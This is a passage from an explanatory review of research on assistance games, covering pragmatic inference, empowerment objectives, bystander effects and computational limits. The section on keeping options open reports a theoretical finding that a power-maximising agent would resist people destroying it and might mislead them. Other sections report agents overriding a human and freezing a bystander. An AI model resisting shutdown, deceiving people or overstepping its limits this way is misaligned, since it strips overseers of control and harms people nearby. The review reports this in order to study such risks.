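This method let Malik and colleagues examine good solutions. In one game, the human wants either a sandwich (one meat, two bread) or a soup (one meat, one bread, two tomatoes), and the agent starts by preparing meat. A human acting as if alone would pick any ingredient that the recipe needs, which often leaves the agent unsure which dish the human wants. In the optimal solution, a human who wants soup prepares tomatoes, and one who wants a sandwich does nothing. Waiting would waste a turn for someone working alone, but here the agent can infer from it that the human doesn't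 want soup.

In simulation, the human and agent who followed the optimal solution always made the right recipe, while the pair using IRL failed up to half the time. But a real person is unlikely to guess that standing still means "sandwich". When the simulated human did not try to inform the agent, the success rate fell to about 70%, or about 40% if the human also made mistakes.

### The limit on literal inference

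A literal human acts as if alone, and a literal agent interprets the human's actions on that assumption. This can prevent the agent from learning enough from an action, however competent the person is. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac demonstrate this with their block-building task, in which the agent has to work out which of two shapes the human wants.

Two blocks are already stacked. The human adds a third block and the agent adds the last. There are two possible shapes: the low shape needs both new blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

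Let b be the agent's initial probability that the human wants the low shape. A literal agent assumes that the human always makes a correct placement and chooses at random when two are equally good. A human who wants the low shape therefore places the block at the side with probability 1, and one who wants the tall shape does so with probability ½. After a side placement, Bayes' rule gives the low shape a probability of

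b × 1 / (b × 1 + (1 − b) × ½) = 2b / (1 + b)

If b is 0.2, the result is 0.4 / 1.2, or about 0.33. The agent still assigns a higher probability to the tall shape, so it puts the last block on top and completes that shape. If the human puts the third block on top instead, the agent assigns the tall shape a probability of 1 and completes it with a block at the side. A human who wants the low shape therefore can't get it with either placement of the third block.

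Assuming a more rational human doesn't help, because 2b / (1 + b) is the limit for a human who never makes a mistake. A side placement is correct for both shapes, so it can't distinguish them even when the human is perfectly competent. The limit is below ½ whenever b is less than ⅓.

### How one round of reasoning removes the limit

The agent can solve this by interpreting the placement as coming from a pedagogic human, who considers how a literal agent would respond. Suppose each correct placement scores 1, each incorrect one scores −1, and the literal agent is noisily rational, so it sometimes makes mistakes.

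With b = 0.2, this agent follows a side placement with another side placement 34% of the time. After a top placement, it is certain of the tall shape, and it wrongly adds another block on top only 12% of the time. The human can therefore expect these total scores:

| Shape the human wants | Third block at the side | Third block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Tall | 1.32 | 1.76 |

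A human who wants the low shape should place the block on the side, and one who wants the tall shape should place it on top. Working alone, the second human would have no preference, but placing the block on top makes the agent less likely to err. A pragmatic agent expects the human to reason this way, so it infers from a side placement that the human wants the low shape. As the agent assumes a more rational human, its probability for the low shape approaches 1 instead of stopping at 0.33.

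The tie breaks only because the literal agent can slip. If it never made mistakes, both placements would score 2 for a human who wanted the tall shape. Real people don't have to follow the convention perfectly, though. At b = 0.2, the low shape is the better guess after a side placement as long as fewer than a quarter of people who want the tall shape start at the side.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies for the whole game under two conditions:

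- **Disjoint signals:** every goal has its own best action or actions for the pedagogic human, and none of them is also best for another goal.
- **No cost:** each of these actions still allows the best result that the pair could have achieved if the agent had known the goal from the start.

The block task meets both conditions, but the office-supplies game meets neither. It has infinitely many values of θ and only three human actions, and the human sometimes gives up a little reward to send the right signal. More generally, a person with only two available actions can't show in one step which of three goals they have.

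Lazarski and Fernández Fisac validated the approach by calculating the agent's belief in the block task for different starting probabilities and levels of rationality, without testing any people. The task is also unusually easy for the pragmatic agent because the correct response in both cases is to place its block at the side. An agent that always put its block there would do equally well without inferring anything.

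### Whether people act pedagogically

People change their behaviour when asked to teach. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments first presented in 2016. In one, 59 people moved through a grid with three possible goals. Those who had to show a partner the goal chose a path that distinguished it from the others in 1.82 of 3 trials on average, compared with 1.05 for those who only had to reach it.

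In the other experiment, 58 people crossed a grid in which each of three colours was either safe or carried a two-point penalty. People who were teaching walked over more of the safe colours and often went back and forth across them. They revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for those who were not teaching. A standard IRL algorithm learned the rewards better from the teachers' paths, even though it didn't account for their intent to teach. Extra steps carried no penalty, so people could teach without lowering their scores much.

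In *Pragmatic Reasoning in Design*, Ying, Van Uitert and colleagues (2026) found similar behaviour when 60 people placed identical-looking keys on trays to help someone else work out which door each key opened. A model that balanced informativeness against walking distance had a correlation of 0.954 with their average choices, compared with 0.316 for a model that considered only distance. However, the averages hide differences between people, as some participants simply chose the efficient tray in one layout.

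Those differences matter because a pragmatic agent can do badly with a literal human. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that this mismatch is never better than the opposite one, a literal agent with a pedagogic human. The proof has three steps:

1. The literal agent is the best partner for a literal human, so replacing it with a pragmatic agent can't improve the result.
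2. The pedagogic human does at least as well with a literal agent as the literal human does, because informing that agent is the purpose of being pedagogic.
3. The pragmatic agent is the best partner for a pedagogic human, so this pair does at least as well as a literal agent with the same human.

The block task shows how large the differences can be. With b = 0.2 and an agent that always takes the action it thinks best, the four pairs build the right shape this often:

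| | Literal human | Pedagogic human |
|---|---|---|
| Literal agent | 80% | 80% |
| Pragmatic agent | 60% | 100% |

The literal agent always builds the tall shape, which is right 80% of the time. The pragmatic agent fails when a literal human who wants the tall shape happens to start at the side. It outperforms the literal agent overall only if more than half of people are pedagogic.

Milli and Dragan then tested both agents on the paths from the coloured-grid experiment. As expected from the theorem, the pragmatic agent did significantly worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal agent did with people who were teaching. More surprisingly, the literal agent also learned slightly better than the pragmatic agent from people who were teaching, though this difference could be due to chance. The pragmatic agent did better with simulated teachers who followed the pedagogic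 model exactly.

One reason is that people varied. The pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70% of the teachers, while the literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the people just doing the task. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which only 70% taught, the pragmatic agent's accuracy fell to 90%, still higher than the literal agent's. Real teachers must therefore have departed from the model in other ways that hurt the pragmatic agent more.

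A mixture of the literal and pedagogic models predicted the teachers' actions far better than either alone, but using it did not improve the agent's inferences. Milli and Dragan prove with a small example that a more accurate human model can even lead to worse inferences. In the example, one goal is twice as common as the other, but the agent assumes that they are equally common. The less accurate human model happens to correct for this error. The example does not explain why the effect might have occurred with real people.

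Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic agent is more responsive to the human, whether or not its model of the human is accurate. In an earlier thesis on the same work, *One Step to Alignment* (2026), Lazarski calls such an agent "corrigible by design", meaning that the human can correct it. In the block task, someone who wants the low shape can always get it from the pragmatic agent but never from the literal one.

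This is a strong argument when people use the same agent repeatedly, though it doesn't refute Milli and Dragan, who are concerned with how well the agent does with people as they are. Someone who gets the low shape by accident can learn to start on top next time, whereas no amount of practice would get someone the low shape from the literal agent. The people in the coloured-grid experiment had no chance to learn this way, because they never saw how anyone responded to their demonstrations.

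Malik and colleagues had 12 people work with both kinds of agent in a virtual kitchen. They found "some encouraging evidence" that people teach and that a pragmatic agent can benefit, but called the study very preliminary. They also told participants which agent expected to be taught, so the study provides little evidence of what people would do without being told.

### Humans who are still finding out what they want

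All these games assume that the human knows the goal from the start. But someone arranging a desk may have to try several layouts before finding a comfortable one. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies an agent that helps a person who is still learning what they prefer.

A multi-armed bandit is a repeated choice between options with unknown average rewards. In the assistive version, each round has three steps:

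1. The human suggests an option, based on the rewards so far.
2. The agent chooses that option or a different one.
3. The human sees the reward, but the agent does not.

If the human already knows which option is best and suggests it most often, the agent can choose the most frequent suggestion, and its total expected loss will stay finite however long the task continues. But the same rule can fail permanently if the human is still learning which option is best.

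Suppose a familiar dish is worth 0.5, and a new one is worth 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise each time it is served. The human tries the new dish, dislikes it and goes back to asking for the familiar one. Once the familiar dish is the most frequent request, the agent serves nothing else. The human learns nothing more about the new dish and loses an average of 0.2 per meal. A better agent would occasionally serve the new dish anyway. Chan and colleagues prove that if the human most often suggests the option with the best average so far, an agent that explores less and less often can ensure that the pair eventually settles on the best option.

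A person who learns badly alone can still be easy to help. Suppose the person repeats an option after a success and switches after a failure. They never settle on the best option, but the agent can infer from each suggestion whether the last choice succeeded. It can then choose as well as if it had seen the rewards itself. In simulations with four options and 50 rounds, the person and agent together earned 3.5 units less reward than they would have by always choosing the best option. The best strategy without help earned 3.2 units less.

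Chan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train agents to help five kinds of simulated learner. The table shows how much each agent changed the learner's total reward.

| How the human chooses | Agent trained for this learner | Agent trained for a human who already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Best option so far, with 10% random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeat after success, switch after failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
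| Each option as often as it seems likely to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Best option so far, with a bonus for uncertain ones | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Near-optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

An agent that assumed the human already knew what to choose left four of the five learners worse off than they were with no help. The near-optimal learner lost a little even with the right agent, because the training was imperfect. In a variant where the agent decided whether to act or let the human act, the agent learned to try all the options first, then watch what the human chose, and finally stick with the human's apparent favourite.

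All the humans in these experiments were simple programs, and the agent needed to know which one it was helping. For example, the first learner in the table lost 2.18 when its agent expected the third. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021) extends the approach to people who avoid risk but also leaves more complex human behaviour to future work.

Lawrence Chan later reassessed the paper in *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*. Chan still thinks it is important to recognise that people may be learning what they want, and considers the main result to be the proof that ignoring this can cause permanent losses. But Chan worries that the setting may be too simple to be interesting, and sees no obvious way to build the idea into practical algorithms. The paper avoided that problem by training agents against known simulated learners.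 Chan thinks even a toy application to real human data would have made it much stronger.

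## Helping without inferring the goal

The approaches so far all depend on the agent learning what the human wants. This can fail if the designer's list of possible goals leaves out the true one, or if the human hasn't settled on a goal. An agent could instead make it easier for the human to do many different things. If heavy objects block a hallway, for example, it can clear a path without knowing which room the human wants to reach. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) contrast this with carrying the person down the hallway, which would make the person passive.

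An agent that helps without inferring the goal has no list of likely goals that could be wrong, and no old evidence to discard when the human changes goals. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, cite the limits on identifying goals from behaviour as another reason to avoid inference. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, point out that IRL is also circular here. It needs demonstrations of someone acting well alongside the agent, but acting well depends on what the agent does, which the designer is still trying to work out.

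### Measuring what the human can influence

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined empowerment in 2005 using mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, in bits:

empowerment(s) = max over p(a) of [ H(S′) − H(S′ | A) ]

H(S′) is the uncertainty about the later state, and H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the human's action A is known. The maximum is over all the ways the human could choose actions, so the result measures the influence available to the human, whether or not they use it.

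Suppose the human is in a room with one open door, which leads to a corridor. The human can stay or leave, and each choice has a certain result. Uncertainty about the result is greatest when both results are equally likely, so empowerment is 1 bit. If the agent opens a second door, onto a garden, there are three possible results and empowerment rises to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. If the second door leads to the same corridor, or is too small for the human to fit through, empowerment stays at 1 bit. With a single door that sticks half the time, empowerment is only 0.32 bits, because trying the door no longer determines where the human ends up.

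An agent can therefore choose which door to open without assigning a probability to any destination. It still needs information about which actions the human can take and what those actions would lead to.

### When the true goal is missing from the list

Du and colleagues compared this approach with goal inference in a small grid. Four blocks surrounded a simulated human who was too weak to move them. The agent could see the human and the blocks but not the goal. The empowerment agent counted the different arrangements of human and blocks it could reach in 1,000 simulated futures, and took the logarithm of that count. The table shows results from 100 trials of each method, with average steps for successful trials only.

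| Agent | Success | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal, true goal on a list of two | 100% | 2.6 |
| Infers the goal, true goal missing from a list of two | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal, every cell on the list | 50% | 2.3 |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |
| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.9 |

Listing every cell as a possible goal didn't help, even though the list then had to include the true goal. The agent sometimes guessed wrong and put a block on the true goal. The simulated human then waited beside the block, which gave the agent no new evidence, so neither moved again. A real person would probably have done something more informative. The layout also mattered. When two blocks trapped the human in a corner, leaving the true goal off the list only lowered success to 92%.

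Du and colleagues then added empowerment to the reward for an agent in the landing game. Calculating it exactly would have been too slow, so they estimated it from the spread of final positions in 10 random simulated flights. Twenty people landed successfully in 33% of episodes with this agent and 17% with an agent trained without the extra reward. The spacecraft flew more slowly and steadily, which made it easier to steer.

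Both agents saw the human's last 20 inputs and earned reward for landing at the right site, so this did not test helping without any information about the goal. The result is good evidence that empowerment can improve an agent trained on raw input, but not that it can replace learning about the goal.

### Learning to estimate empowerment

Simulating possible futures becomes impractical in larger tasks. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) therefore trained neural networks to estimate empowerment from experience. They also redefined it as "effective empowerment", which measures how much influence the human's actual behaviour has rather than the most influence any behaviour could have, so opening a garden door adds nothing if the human never visits the garden.

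One network learns to pick out, from a set of later states, the one that really followed a given state and pair of actions. To do this well, it has to learn how much likelier those actions made each later state. A second network does the same without seeing the human's action. The difference between their scores estimates

log [ P(later state | state, both actions) / P(later state | state, agent's action) ]

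The agent's reward is the average of this quantity, which is the mutual information between the human's action and the later state. If the human's press doesn't help predict where the cart goes, the agent gets no reward.

Myers and colleagues also proved a link with what the human wants. Let E be the total effective empowerment, β how rational the human is, and J the human's expected reward, averaged over all the reward functions the human might have. Then, if the agent looks far enough ahead,

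J ≥ (e / β) × √E

The proof first shows that, over a long enough period, the human's actions help predict the future only by carrying information about what the human wants, so empowerment can't exceed that information. It then shows that a noisily rational human's actions carry much information about the reward only if some actions are much better than others, which requires the human to be able to earn a good reward.

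The theorem assumes that the human can eventually reach every state, and that all reward functions are about equally likely. The second assumption is doubtful in a kitchen, where people want a meal cooked far more often than they want a spoon left behind the fridge. Myers and colleagues note that other distributions would need a correction favouring the states people are more likely to want, but to make that correction the designer needs to know something about people's goals. The theorem also guarantees a minimum only for the average across goals, so an agent could meet that minimum and still be little use to someone with an unusual goal.

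In the block task, the new method did about as well as Du's with two blocks and much better with five or more. Myers and colleagues also tested it in Overcooked, a cooking game, with a simulated human trained by imitation. The table shows the average reward in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferred reward | Du's method | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
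| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The agent that inferred a reward function was a weak baseline because it never clearly outperformed one that acted at random. The experiments included no real people.

### Completing the obvious and stopping

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to language models that suggest code. These models often write past the obvious part of a program and guess at decisions the human wanted to make. To train an agent to stop before that point without feedback from people, the researchers cut existing programs at random points and had a language model estimate the probability of the text that came next. They kept the longest stretch whose probability was above a threshold and trained the agent to suggest exactly that stretch.

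The justification is that a piece of text can't carry more information about the rest of a program than it contains. Predictable text contains little information, so a human who has to type it has little influence on the program. However, the method finds unpredictable points, which are not always important. An arbitrary variable name, for example, can be hard to predict but make no difference to the rest of the program.

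Eighteen people tried both the agent and the untrained model on programming problems, with the untrained model limited to 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per suggestion. Most of them (78%) said they would enjoy using the agent more. It made fewer suggestions than the untrained model (208 per person instead of 333), its suggestions were about half as long, and people accepted 8.1% of them instead of 6.2%. With one small model trained this way, a simulated programmer solved more than twice the share of problems solved with the best alternative.

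The study shows that knowing when to stop is valuable for an agent, but it is weaker evidence against inferring goals. Predictable text is what most of the likely programs share, so the agent uses a good deal of knowledge about what people tend to want. It resembles the cart agent that goes up the stem of the T, except that it leaves the turn to the human. Ellis and colleagues didn't compare it with an agent that tried to infer the program's purpose, and all the problems came from programming contests.

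### How attainable goals become visible

Empowerment can be high even when the human can't get anything they want. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, examine this by comparing empowerment with two other measures:

- **Goal revelation** is the mutual information between the human's goal and the path, meaning the sequence of states that follows. It measures how much an observer could learn about the goal by watching what happens.
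- **Individual power**, which comes from Heitzig and Potham, is log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ. C(g) is the probability that the human would achieve goal g if they pursued it, reduced for delay. A larger ζ gives more weight to goals the human can achieve reliably.

The main result is a chain of inequalities:

B ≤ goal revelation ≤ influence the human exercises ≤ empowerment

B is a minimum that rises with individual power. For example, suppose there are two equally likely goals and the human achieves the intended one 90% of the time. An observer who guesses the goal from the outcome is then right at least 90% of the time, so by Fano's inequality the outcome gives at least 0.53 bits of information about the goal. The upper limits hold because the goal can affect the path only through the human's actions.

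None of these inequalities holds in reverse. Suppose the human has four possible goals and three steps, and the agent must choose between two control panels. One panel has seven switches that have nothing to do with any goal. At each step the human can flip a switch or do nothing, which gives 8³ = 512 possible paths, or 9 bits of empowerment. The other panel lets the human achieve any one of the four goals at any of the three steps, or none, which gives 13 paths, or 3.7 bits, so an agent that maximises empowerment chooses the panel of switches.

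Effective empowerment would avoid this mistake if the human ignored the switches. But if the human flipped them idly because nothing else worked, the agent would count that as influence.

Maximising goal revelation can fail too. Suppose the human always presses the button meant to move the cart towards the goal, but the buttons are wired backwards. The cart's path then reveals the goal perfectly, but the cart always finishes at the wrong end. Reversing the wiring changes neither empowerment nor goal revelation, but it sharply reduces individual power. As in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, something has to specify which outcomes count as success.

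These examples are deliberately extreme, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. The best state was the same under empowerment and goal revelation in only 57.8% of environments, even though every outcome was a possible goal and no buttons were swapped.

The chain implies that if an agent makes many goals reliably achievable, anyone who watches can also infer the human's goal. But they may infer it too late to help, because the path they watch includes the outcome. For example, an observer who learns the goal by seeing the cart arrive at cell 7 learns it only after the agent's work is done.

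The result also assumes that everyone can see the full state, that the human has one goal at a time, and that the model of how the human would pursue each goal is accurate. Individual power therefore still needs the list of goals and the human model, but the list can be very broad, and the agent doesn't have to decide which goal the human has.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest a version for monitoring systems in use. It calculates the minimum goal revelation from how often people achieve their goal and how many of the listed goals a typical session satisfies. For example, with ten goals, a 90% success rate and two goals satisfied per session, the minimum is 1.65 bits out of a possible 3.32. Someone still has to record which goal each person was pursuing. The researchers warn against training a system to raise this minimum, because that would corrupt the measurement.

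### Keeping options open or finishing the task

An agent that knows the goal can usually help more. In Du's grid, the empowerment agent took more than twice as many steps as the agent that knew the goal. In Overcooked, the agent waited for the human to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, even though a different pot was nearly full.

More seriously, finishing a task often removes options. Suppose the cart agent earns 1 bit for every press it obeys, with γ = 0.9, and expects "left" and "right" equally often. Starting from cell 4, the agent gets 5.4 bits if it obeys every press, but 7.9 if it obeys presses in cells 3 to 5 and turns back whenever the cart reaches cell 2 or 6. The episode then never ends, and the human never reaches the goal.

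Du and colleagues saw something similar in the landing game. When they gave empowerment too much weight, the agent overrode the human and hovered. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family who decide to have a child, which leaves them with far fewer holiday options. An agent that maximised their options might hinder them.

Measuring power by what the human can achieve fixes the problem in the cart example. If the agent obeys every press, the human can reach whichever end they choose with probability 64/65, so individual power is about 0.96 bits with ζ = 2 and no penalty for delay. If the agent keeps turning back, the human can reach neither end, so the agent gets no credit for the presses it obeyed.

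Heitzig and Potham's measure also accounts for human mistakes, so more options are not always better. They show that the best number of options for a noisily rational human is about (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1). With β = 2 and ζ = 2, this is about six, and the human picks the intended option about 60% of the time. If the human gives the wrong command 10% of the time, the agent should typically ask for confirmation once before acting.

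Heitzig and Potham find that the same reasoning would usually lead their agent to stop people from destroying it, because those people would permanently lose its help. The agent might also mislead people about what others will do if false beliefs helped them achieve more. The paper does not test these theoretical predictions in experiments, but they are good reasons not to treat human power as a safe objective by itself.

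Combining the two approaches seems more promising than choosing between them. Du and colleagues suggest that if an agent traps someone by guessing their goal wrong, it could switch to empowerment, which would lead it to move the block. Heitzig and Potham propose giving every goal equal weight at first, then adjusting the weights as the human's behaviour provides evidence of their goal. The agent could then keep many goals achievable early on and concentrate on the likely ones later.

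### Helping one person at another's expense

An agent that gives one person more options can take options away from someone else. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues tested this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), using 5 × 5 grids where a simulated human and a bystander each had places to reach. They trained agents to help only the human, and counted how often the bystander's effective empowerment was lower than with an agent that acted at random. Each row of the table covers 100 layouts.

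| What the agent can do | Maximises the human's empowerment | Infers the human's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some agents stood on the bystander's goal or blocked a narrow gap. Others left the bystander trapped in a corner because the human had no use for it. Inferring the human's goal didn't solve the problem and did significantly more harm in the last two rows. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring agent treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze the bystander to prevent them. The empowerment agent already expected the bystander to move at random, so it had less reason to freeze the bystander.

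One remedy is to reward the agent for both people's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original agent had disempowered the bystander, this change raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But it also significantly reduced the human's reward, and the measure doesn't determine how much weight each person should get.

Heitzig and Potham propose giving more weight to people with less power. They combine individual power as −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), where I is each person's power and ξ sets how strongly the measure protects the weakest. If two people have 1 bit each and ξ = 1, no gain for one can make up for the other losing that bit. With ξ = 3, the same is true for eight people with 1 bit each, even if the other seven all gain. This weighting would discourage an agent from freezing a bystander, but the agent would need a model of how every person nearby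 pursues their goals.

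## Whether assistance games can be solved at realistic size

An assistance game defines what the best agent would do when only the human knows the goal, but finding that agent may take too much computation. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier work had tackled only games with fewer than 20 possible goals, and that researchers had largely dismissed the approach for complex tasks.

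### Where the cost comes from

The cart task is easy because the agent can summarise everything it has seen in one number, the lead. After 20 presses there are about a million possible sequences but only 21 possible leads. Most tasks have no summary this short. With 100 possible goals, the agent's belief consists of 100 probabilities, one for each goal. The agent needs a good action for every belief it might reach, and each action affects which beliefs it will reach later.

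In an assistance game, the planner also has to choose the human's policy. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac point out that how an action changes the belief about the human's goal depends on that whole policy, because what the action reveals depends on what the human would have done with a different goal. If the planner changes what the human should do for one goal, the same action may become weaker or stronger evidence for all the others.

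The number of possible policies grows very quickly, even if the human acts only once and the agent responds once. The human's policy assigns an action to each goal, and the agent's policy assigns a response to each human action. With N goals, H human actions and A agent actions, there are

Hᴺ × Aᴴ

pairs of policies. For 10 goals and five actions each, that is about 30 billion. With 20 goals it is about 300 quadrillion.

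### How hard the worst cases are

Fern and colleagues proved that the agent's task is hard even when the agent knows exactly how the human behaves for each goal. It is PSPACE-complete to decide whether any policy for the agent reaches a given expected reward within a given number of steps. This makes the problem as hard as any that a computer can solve with unlimited time and an amount of memory polynomial in the problem's size.

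The proof turns logical formulas into assistance problems. One example is the formula "for every x there is a y such that (x or y) and (not x or not y)", where x and y are each true or false. The human's hidden goal is one of the two bracketed clauses, chosen at random. The human sets x at random, the agent then sets y, and the reward is 1 if the chosen clause is true. The agent can always succeed by making y the opposite of x. If it had to set y first, its expected reward would be only 0.75. In general, the agent can achieve the full expected reward only if the formula is true, and checking whether long formulas of this kind are true is PSPACE-complete.

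POMDPs are generally somewhat easier to solve when the outcome of every action is certain, but assistance games are not, because the human's random choices can replace the randomness in the environment.

The human in this proof is very unusual because the choice of x reveals nothing about the hidden clause, so the agent learns the goal only when the episode ends. Fern and colleagues call such cases "quite pathological" compared with realistic ones, in which people usually reveal their goals by pursuing them. If P ≠ PSPACE, as most computer scientists believe, the theorem rules out an algorithm that is fast and optimal for every hidden-goal problem, but not one that works well on the tasks people need help with.

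An agent can be provably close to the best possible even when finding the best policy is infeasible. For example, in the restricted problem where wrong offers of help are harmless, finding the best policy is still PSPACE-complete if the environment is random. But the short-sighted agent described earlier is guaranteed to make few wrong offers, and it is optimal if only one action suits each goal in each state.

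### Learning a convention over many rounds

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues studied the other source of difficulty, choosing the human's and agent's policies together. In their game, each round has its own goal, which only the human sees. The human takes one action, the agent responds with one action, and both see a reward between 0 and 1.

They measure performance by assistance regret. Over T rounds, it is

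α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (total reward actually earned)

The best pair is the one that would have earned the most reward over the same sequence of goals. The comparison is with that pair's full reward if α is 1, and with 63% of that reward if α is 0.63.

Suppose that in each round a person at a workbench needs one of six tools, A to F. The person has two buttons, and the agent responds to each by bringing one of three trays. The reward is 1 if the tray contains the needed tool.

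| Tray | Tools |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C |
| 2 | D, E, F |
| 3 | B, C, D, E |

Once the agent has settled on a tray for each button, the human's best policy is simply to press the button that brings today's tool, so the planner only has to choose the agent's response to each button. Tray 1 alone covers three tools, but it adds only one if the other button already brings tray 3. This kind of diminishing return is called submodularity, and researchers already had efficient methods for finding good, though not always perfect, solutions to submodular problems. For example, picking the largest tray first leads to five of the six tools, while trays 1 and 2 together cover all six.

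Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use a more sophisticated algorithm. It first allows each button's weight to be split among several trays, which makes the problem smooth enough for the solution to improve a little after every round. It then uses the weights to pick one tray per button at random.

The figure of 63% comes from this last step. Suppose there are k buttons, and each gives a weight of 1/k to a tray that contains the hammer. The weights add up to 1, so the smooth version counts the hammer as fully covered. But if the algorithm draws a tray for each button separately, the chance that at least one contains the hammer is

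1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ

This is 0.75 for two buttons and 0.65 for ten, and it approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, as the number of buttons grows.

The human and the agent must also reach matching policies without seeing each other's. The human's algorithm computes a pair of policies and follows the human's half. The agent finds the other half by trial and error, keeping a separate record of what works after each human action. It must relearn whenever the human's policy changes, so the human's algorithm is designed to change policies rarely, and the agent's algorithm is designed to adapt quickly.

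With α = 1 − 1/e, the regret grows roughly as T^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round shrinks as T^(−1/4), and halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. If the human and the agent can agree on a code beforehand, the regret grows roughly as √T, and halving the average shortfall takes four times as many rounds. The code includes a random sequence of actions that means "the plan has changed", after which the human states the agent's new policy. With four buttons, four agent actions and a million rounds, the signal takes 20 presses and the new policy another four. The chance of sending the signal by accident at any point is at most one in a million.

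These growth rates also leave out large factors. With ten actions each, the T^(3/4) bound is about 100 × T^(3/4), even without its constant and logarithmic factors. Since the total reward can't exceed T, the guarantee is trivial for at least the first 100 million rounds. The algorithms may do much better in practice, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues note that the dependence on the number of actions may be loose.

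### Why no efficient algorithm can guarantee more

Choosing a limited number of trays to cover as many tools as possible is the maximum coverage problem. In 1998, Feige proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish cases where the allowed number of trays can cover every tool from cases where they can cover only slightly more than 63% of them.

Suppose an efficient learning algorithm for assistance games could guarantee 70%. Someone could then turn a coverage problem into a simulated assistance game, draw tools at random and run the algorithm until its average regret was small. If a perfect choice of trays existed, at least one of the policies the algorithm tried would probably cover nearly 70% of the tools. If the best choice covered only 64%, no policy could cover more than that, so checking the policies would distinguish the two cases.

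This would imply RP = NP, meaning that fast randomised algorithms exist for many problems that computer scientists believe have none. The limit applies even when the human's actions serve only as signals and every reward is 0 or 1. However, it only rules out guarantees that cover every game. The perfect answer for the workbench is easy to find, and in the block task, where each shape has its own signal that doesn't reduce the reward, one round of reasoning gives the best possible result.

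The positive result depends on three assumptions that are hard to satisfy with real people:

- **The agent sees the reward after every round.** A person would have to rate each response, or the agent would need some other reliable sign of success.
- **The human follows a prescribed learning algorithm.** The agent's half is fairly flexible, but the human's half involves calculations that nobody would do while looking for a hammer.
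- **The goals are fixed in advance.** They can change from round to round, but not in response to what the human and agent do.

Without the third assumption, an adversary could choose each goal to exploit the pair's current policies. With three goals and two buttons, the adversary can hold the pair to an average reward of ½, even though some fixed pair of policies would have earned at least ⅔. The third assumption is less worrying than the second because real people don't choose their goals to defeat their own assistant.

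Each round is also a single exchange, so the agent never gathers evidence about one goal over many steps. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave longer interactions under one goal for future work. Fern and colleagues proved that these longer interactions are hard, so the efficient algorithms don't contradict their earlier theorem.

### A building task with 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals

Laidlaw and colleagues gave up guarantees and tested how well an agent could learn to help in a much larger task. A human and an agent build a house together in a version of Minecraft. The space is 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each either empty or containing one of nine kinds of block. Only the human sees the plan of the house. Placing or breaking a block correctly earns 1 point, and doing so incorrectly loses 1. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, so the agent can't list them all.

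Instead, its neural network predicts what each cell should contain, which takes about 11,000 probabilities. This discards some information, such as whether two uncertain walls must be the same height. But the reward is a sum over individual blocks, so the agent needs only a cell's probabilities to estimate the immediate value of placing a block there.

The system, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero can calculate the result of any move. Here, the result depends on what the human does next and on a house the agent can't see. The network therefore has four outputs: promising actions, the expected future reward, the human's likely next action and the likely contents of each cell. To choose an action, the agent repeats these steps many times:

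1. It picks an action that looks promising or that it has rarely tried.
2. It draws a human response from its predictions.
3. It estimates the reward by averaging over the houses it considers possible.
4. It continues until it reaches a situation it has not yet examined, estimates the future reward from there, and uses the total to update its estimates for the earlier actions.

During training, the network learns to predict the real house and the simulated human's actions. It also learns to choose the actions that the search rated highest.

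The comparison was with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method that learns directly from reward. The table shows results on houses not in the training data, with a simulated human.

| Agent | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
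| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

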